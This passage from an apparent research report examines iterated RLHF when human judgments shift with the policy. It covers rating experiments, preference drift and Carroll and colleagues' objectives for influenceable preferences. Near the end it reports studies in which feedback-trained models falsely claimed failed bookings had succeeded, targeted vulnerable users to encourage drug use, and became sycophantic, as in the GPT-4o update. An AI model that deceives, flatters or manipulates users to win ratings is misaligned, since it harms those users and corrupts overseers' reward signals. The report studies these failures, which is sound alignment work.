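These results seem to conflict with the simulations of Wolf and colleagues, where repeated retraining narrowed the gap between the reward model and the gold model. Part of the difference is that Wolf and colleagues compared later rounds with the first, while Gauthier and colleagues compared ordinary retraining with a corrected version. Retraining can improve on a single round and still do worse than a corrected method.

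The remaining difference comes from the experimental conditions. In the ten-dimensional test, collapse was severe with 32 units per layer and largely disappeared with 256. The small network also approached the peak when it kept the full history of samples, but enlarging its memory from 1 sample to 500 did not reliably help. Pooling and restarting from the base policy worked best for Wolf and colleagues, whereas Gauthier and colleagues' policies always continued from the previous round.

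With enough capacity and coverage, the best fit no longer depends on the policy, so the derivative dφ*/dθ is zero. The steering term then vanishes, and the ordinary gradient is the full gradient. The one-parameter example fails only because the reward model lacks capacity. Pooling doesn't help there, because φ stays positive as long as the pool contains any copy of response 1. Giving each response its own score would solve the problem in one round.

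With pairwise comparisons, giving the reward model more capacity does not always remove the steering term. If preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit still depends on the policy, so the term can remain. Whether dropping it does harm depends on the preferences. In the earlier example where A beats both other responses, ordinary retraining found A without any correction.

The language-model test did little to separate these conditions. Only the last layer of its reward model was trainable, and each round added only one new comparison, far fewer than in the simulations of Wolf and colleagues. Repeating the test with a fully trainable reward model and pooled comparisons would show how much of the correction's advantage remains.

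## Human judgments that change with the policy

The last few sections kept the table of preference probabilities fixed, even where the reward model's scores changed with the policy. If people's judgments depend on the policy, the table changes too, so the learned scores would differ between policies even with unlimited comparisons and a perfectly flexible reward model.

Human judgments could change with the policy in three ways. People may grade a response against what the system usually produces, so the same answer could impress them from a weak model and disappoint them from a strong one. They may grade it against the other responses shown with it. Or using the system may change what they want, and the change may last.

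### Grading against earlier behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports the clearest experiment, in which online workers were asked to train a simulated dog to reach a yellow goal on a grid as fast as possible without crossing green cells. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step the worker set a slider, coded from −50 to 50, whose labels included praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock.

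The dog in fact followed a script. For two episodes its performance was bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group. In the third it was alright for every group, so all workers saw the same action in the same place at the first step of that episode.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

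People rewarded the step when it improved on what they had seen and punished it otherwise. Each group's feedback differed significantly from zero, and the "bad" group differed significantly from the other two. Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, but fatigue would have the same effect. Fatigue is a poor explanation here because all the workers had already been through two episodes.

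The workers knew in advance which kind of dog they had, so the description may have shaped their expectations as much as the behaviour did. Someone who judged purely by improvement should have been neutral about an alright dog that repeated itself and harshest on a good dog that got worse. The averages ran in the opposite order, although the difference between those two groups was not significant. A fixed standard that people relax for a beginner would explain the results about as well. The paper's text doesn't state how many people took part.

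MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage, the value of an action minus the average value of the policy's actions. For a chatbot that gives one response to a prompt, the advantage is r(x, y) minus the policy's average score on that prompt. As with the group average in GRPO, subtracting this average does not affect the trained policy, so the feedback still corresponds to a fixed score for each response.

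When developers pool ratings from different policies, the reward model can rank responses incorrectly. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and people rate each response by how far it exceeds the current average. An early policy gives A and B equally often, so A gets −0.5 and B gets +0.5. A later policy always gives C, which people have come to expect, so they rate it 0. A reward model fitted to all these ratings puts B above C, and the next round of training brings back B, the worse response. If people compared B with C directly, they would subtract the same expectation from both, and the error would not arise.

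MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar error on a real robot using TAMER, an older method that treats feedback as samples of a fixed reward function. They gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, and trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it one more reward for staying, and it drove off, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier totals and lowered the stored estimate for staying. Their own algorithm, COACH, changes the policy directly in proportion to the feedback, so any positive reward for an action strengthens that action.

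The evidence for language models is less direct. Bai and colleagues suggested a similar effect among their crowdworkers but did not test for it. The dog experiment could be adapted fairly easily to do so. Annotators could spend an hour with either a weak or a strong model, and both groups could then rate the same responses.

### Grading against the other response

Comparing two responses cancels a shared expectation, but people then never see either response alone. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews behavioural research in which people choose A over B but rate B higher, or change their choice when an irrelevant option appears.

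When people compare exactly two responses, these effects do not make the table of preferences change as the policy is retrained. The probability that people prefer y to z already includes any effect that seeing z has on their opinion of y, though the table may violate the Bradley-Terry model. If people see more than two responses at once, or rate each one separately while others are in view, a response's rating can depend on the others shown. Those come from the policy, so retraining it can change the ratings.

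In PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, participants rated up to four opening answers from different models. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real preference to report. The ratings could also have changed because the other answers shown alongside were different, and an experiment that varied only those answers would separate the two explanations.

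Human judgments can be unstable without depending on the policy. If people prefer A to B in 75% of contexts, and the policy has no effect on which context they are in, 75% is a fixed preference probability. But a response can affect the context in which people judge it. In a second dataset, one annotator rated a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 out of 100 for harm, and a reworded version of it at 0. If people react to the wording of responses in the same way, training will favour whichever wording scores best. Their susceptibility to that wording may never change, in which case their ratings are a poor proxy for a fixed preference.

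### Wanting something different after use

Judgments also drift when no AI system is involved. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When a pair was repeated, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, most often on the harder pairs. To show that a chatbot changed its users' preferences, researchers have to find more change than this. Drift of this kind comes from outside the policy, and researchers can simulate it by switching the labels at a set time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), for example, replaces a helpfulness score with a safety score partway through the data.

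*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that using an AI itself changes people's preferences. In a trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human.

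| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group, which served as a control, hardly changed, so ordinary drift does not explain the shift in the other two groups. In the same researchers' shorter experiments, a single five-minute conversation about an emotional experience was enough to make a difference. Among participants randomly assigned to talk to an AI, 70.1% wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to talk to a human stranger.

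It is less clear that people's underlying wants changed. The conversations also raised their opinion of how supportive an AI can be. Participants who had originally asked for a human ended up rating the AI about as supportive as those who had asked for an AI had expected. They may have wanted the same thing throughout and learned that an AI provided more of it than they had thought. The answers are also self-reported, and they concern whom people want to talk to, not which of two responses they prefer. Nobody retrained a model on the new answers, so the trial covers the system's effect on people but not the effect of their answers on the system.

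Changes in people give training a reason to choose one policy over another only if they depend on which policy people used. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that participants felt closer to a language model and told it more about themselves over successive sessions, whether or not the model was personalised. The model's style did matter in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a study that included 12 sessions over three weeks and whose title states its main finding.

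There is also evidence that preferences are stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of the PRISM participants after two years. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may readily endorse their own words, and they could keep a general wish such as "be accurate" even if their judgments of particular answers changed a lot. But the participants' choices also suggest stable preferences. In blind tests in 2025, two models fine-tuned on the 2023 ratings won 31.8% and 28.5% of first choices among four models, compared with 22.0% for the model they started from. Part of that lead came from longer answers.

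### Which of a person's preferences should count

If preferences change with use, developers have to decide whether to train on a person's earlier or later judgments, which may disagree. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that most language models are trained on the assumption that preferences are fixed, so the question doesn't arise. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem by adding a "cognitive state" to the standard model of sequential decisions. This state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens. The AI system's actions can change it, and each state has its own reward function.

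In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing. In his original state Bob scores each exposure at −100. Once he believes, he scores it at +100 and wants more. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0, that Bob starts as a non-believer, and that the system acts three times. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

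| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each moment | Exposure, −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob at the end, for every step | Exposure, 300 | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start, for every step | Nothing | Locks in whatever he wanted at the start |
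| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the system | Nothing | Gives up on helping him do better than that |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each moment, if the system leaves the course of his preferences unchanged | Nothing | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, for the next step only | Nothing | Can still favour clickbait, and limits capability |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that someone has judged correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to make that judgment |
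| Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable | Every possible Bob, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Nothing | May allow only inaction |

Most of the objectives protect Bob here, but each fails in other cases. If Bob starts as a believer, the initial-reward objective keeps him one, and steers him back if he recovers by chance. It can also move people away from the preferences it is meant to satisfy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system motivates him to become one, and he then hates being a poet.

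The scores alone don't determine which version of Bob is right. If the system played him classical music instead, with the same scores, many people would call the influence a good education. Carroll and colleagues therefore doubt that there is a definitive notion of the best policy when preferences change. They see a trade-off between systems that do little beyond what every version of the person would accept and systems whose designers decide which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having settled this question.

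They place standard RLHF closest to the final-reward objective, because people judge a response after reading it, when it has already affected them. They also list it under the myopic objective. Regular retraining may not help, because once Bob is a believer, he will say in a new survey of his preferences that he wants more of the same, which makes the outcome a stable point.

A small calculation, done for this report, shows how this could work in iterated RLHF. A prompt has two kinds of response, A and B, and the base policy gives each half the time. Let p be the share of B in the current policy, and suppose that people's preferences shift toward what they receive, so that the chance of their preferring B to A is 0.3 + 0.4p. Each round's reward model fits this chance exactly. At β = 1, the policy settles at p = 0.5 wherever it starts. At β = 0.2, a policy that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.69,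 0.82 and 0.93 and settles at 0.98, while one that starts at 0.4 settles at 0.02. From either start, 69% of people end up preferring the kind of response they mostly receive, and the comparisons don't reveal that the policy could have settled on the other kind.

If people instead tire of what they see, so that the chance is 0.7 − 0.4p, the policy at β = 0.2 goes from 0.6 to 0.31, 0.82 and 0.07, and keeps oscillating. This is the hawk-dove pattern with steps so large that the policy overshoots its balance point every time.

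### Training on users' own ratings

User ratings are a natural place to look for these effects, because the people giving the feedback also use the system. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested training on user feedback with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each iteration, other language models played users and gave the latest policy's conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the policy then trained on those labels. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only individual responses marked good or bad, not pairs.

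The policy started as a safety-trained version of Llama 3, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations. In one setting, the policy had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error, which the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the policy admitted the error, and after training it often said that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked a chatbot for support with harmful wishes such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of these users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to identify them from cues in their background descriptions and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

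The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false booking claims, but the policy then tended to talk users out of booking, a behavior that is harder to detect.

These results mostly concern ratings that were a poor proxy from the start. The simulated users followed fixed instructions, and some rated badly because they could not see the error, others because they enjoyed encouragement. In one setting, which comes closer to changing judgments, a user unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice. If the chatbot's answer led the user to try it, the user had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Training raised the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic,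 and no change carried over from one iteration to the next because every conversation began with a new simulated user.

The best-known case with real users is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a reward signal from user ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update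 anyway.

Nothing in this account suggests that users' preferences changed. The update was out for only a few days, and the failure would have happened even with stable preferences, as long as quick ratings measure something different from what users value over time. Kirk and colleagues measured a similar gap. Their fine-tuned models were more sycophantic than the others by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher even after controlling for length.

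In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the terms of Carroll and colleagues, this lengthens the horizon over which the system earns reward. They show that a longer horizon can remove the incentive for clickbait, since disappointed users eventually stop responding to it. But a longer horizon also gives a change in the user more time to increase total reward. Converting Bob loses the system 100 in reward in the first step, but the system recovers the loss in the second and has a net gain from the third.

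Cursor updates its coding agent several times a day from its users' behaviour, which is closer to a continuous loop than the GPT-4o update was. If users keep more of the agent's edits from one month to the next, the agent may have improved or they may have grown used to its style, and a log of accepted edits doesn't show which. A company could find out by leaving a random group of users on an old version for a few months, then asking them and the users of the newer version to compare the same pairs of responses. If the two groups' choices differed, the newer version would have changed its users' judgments.
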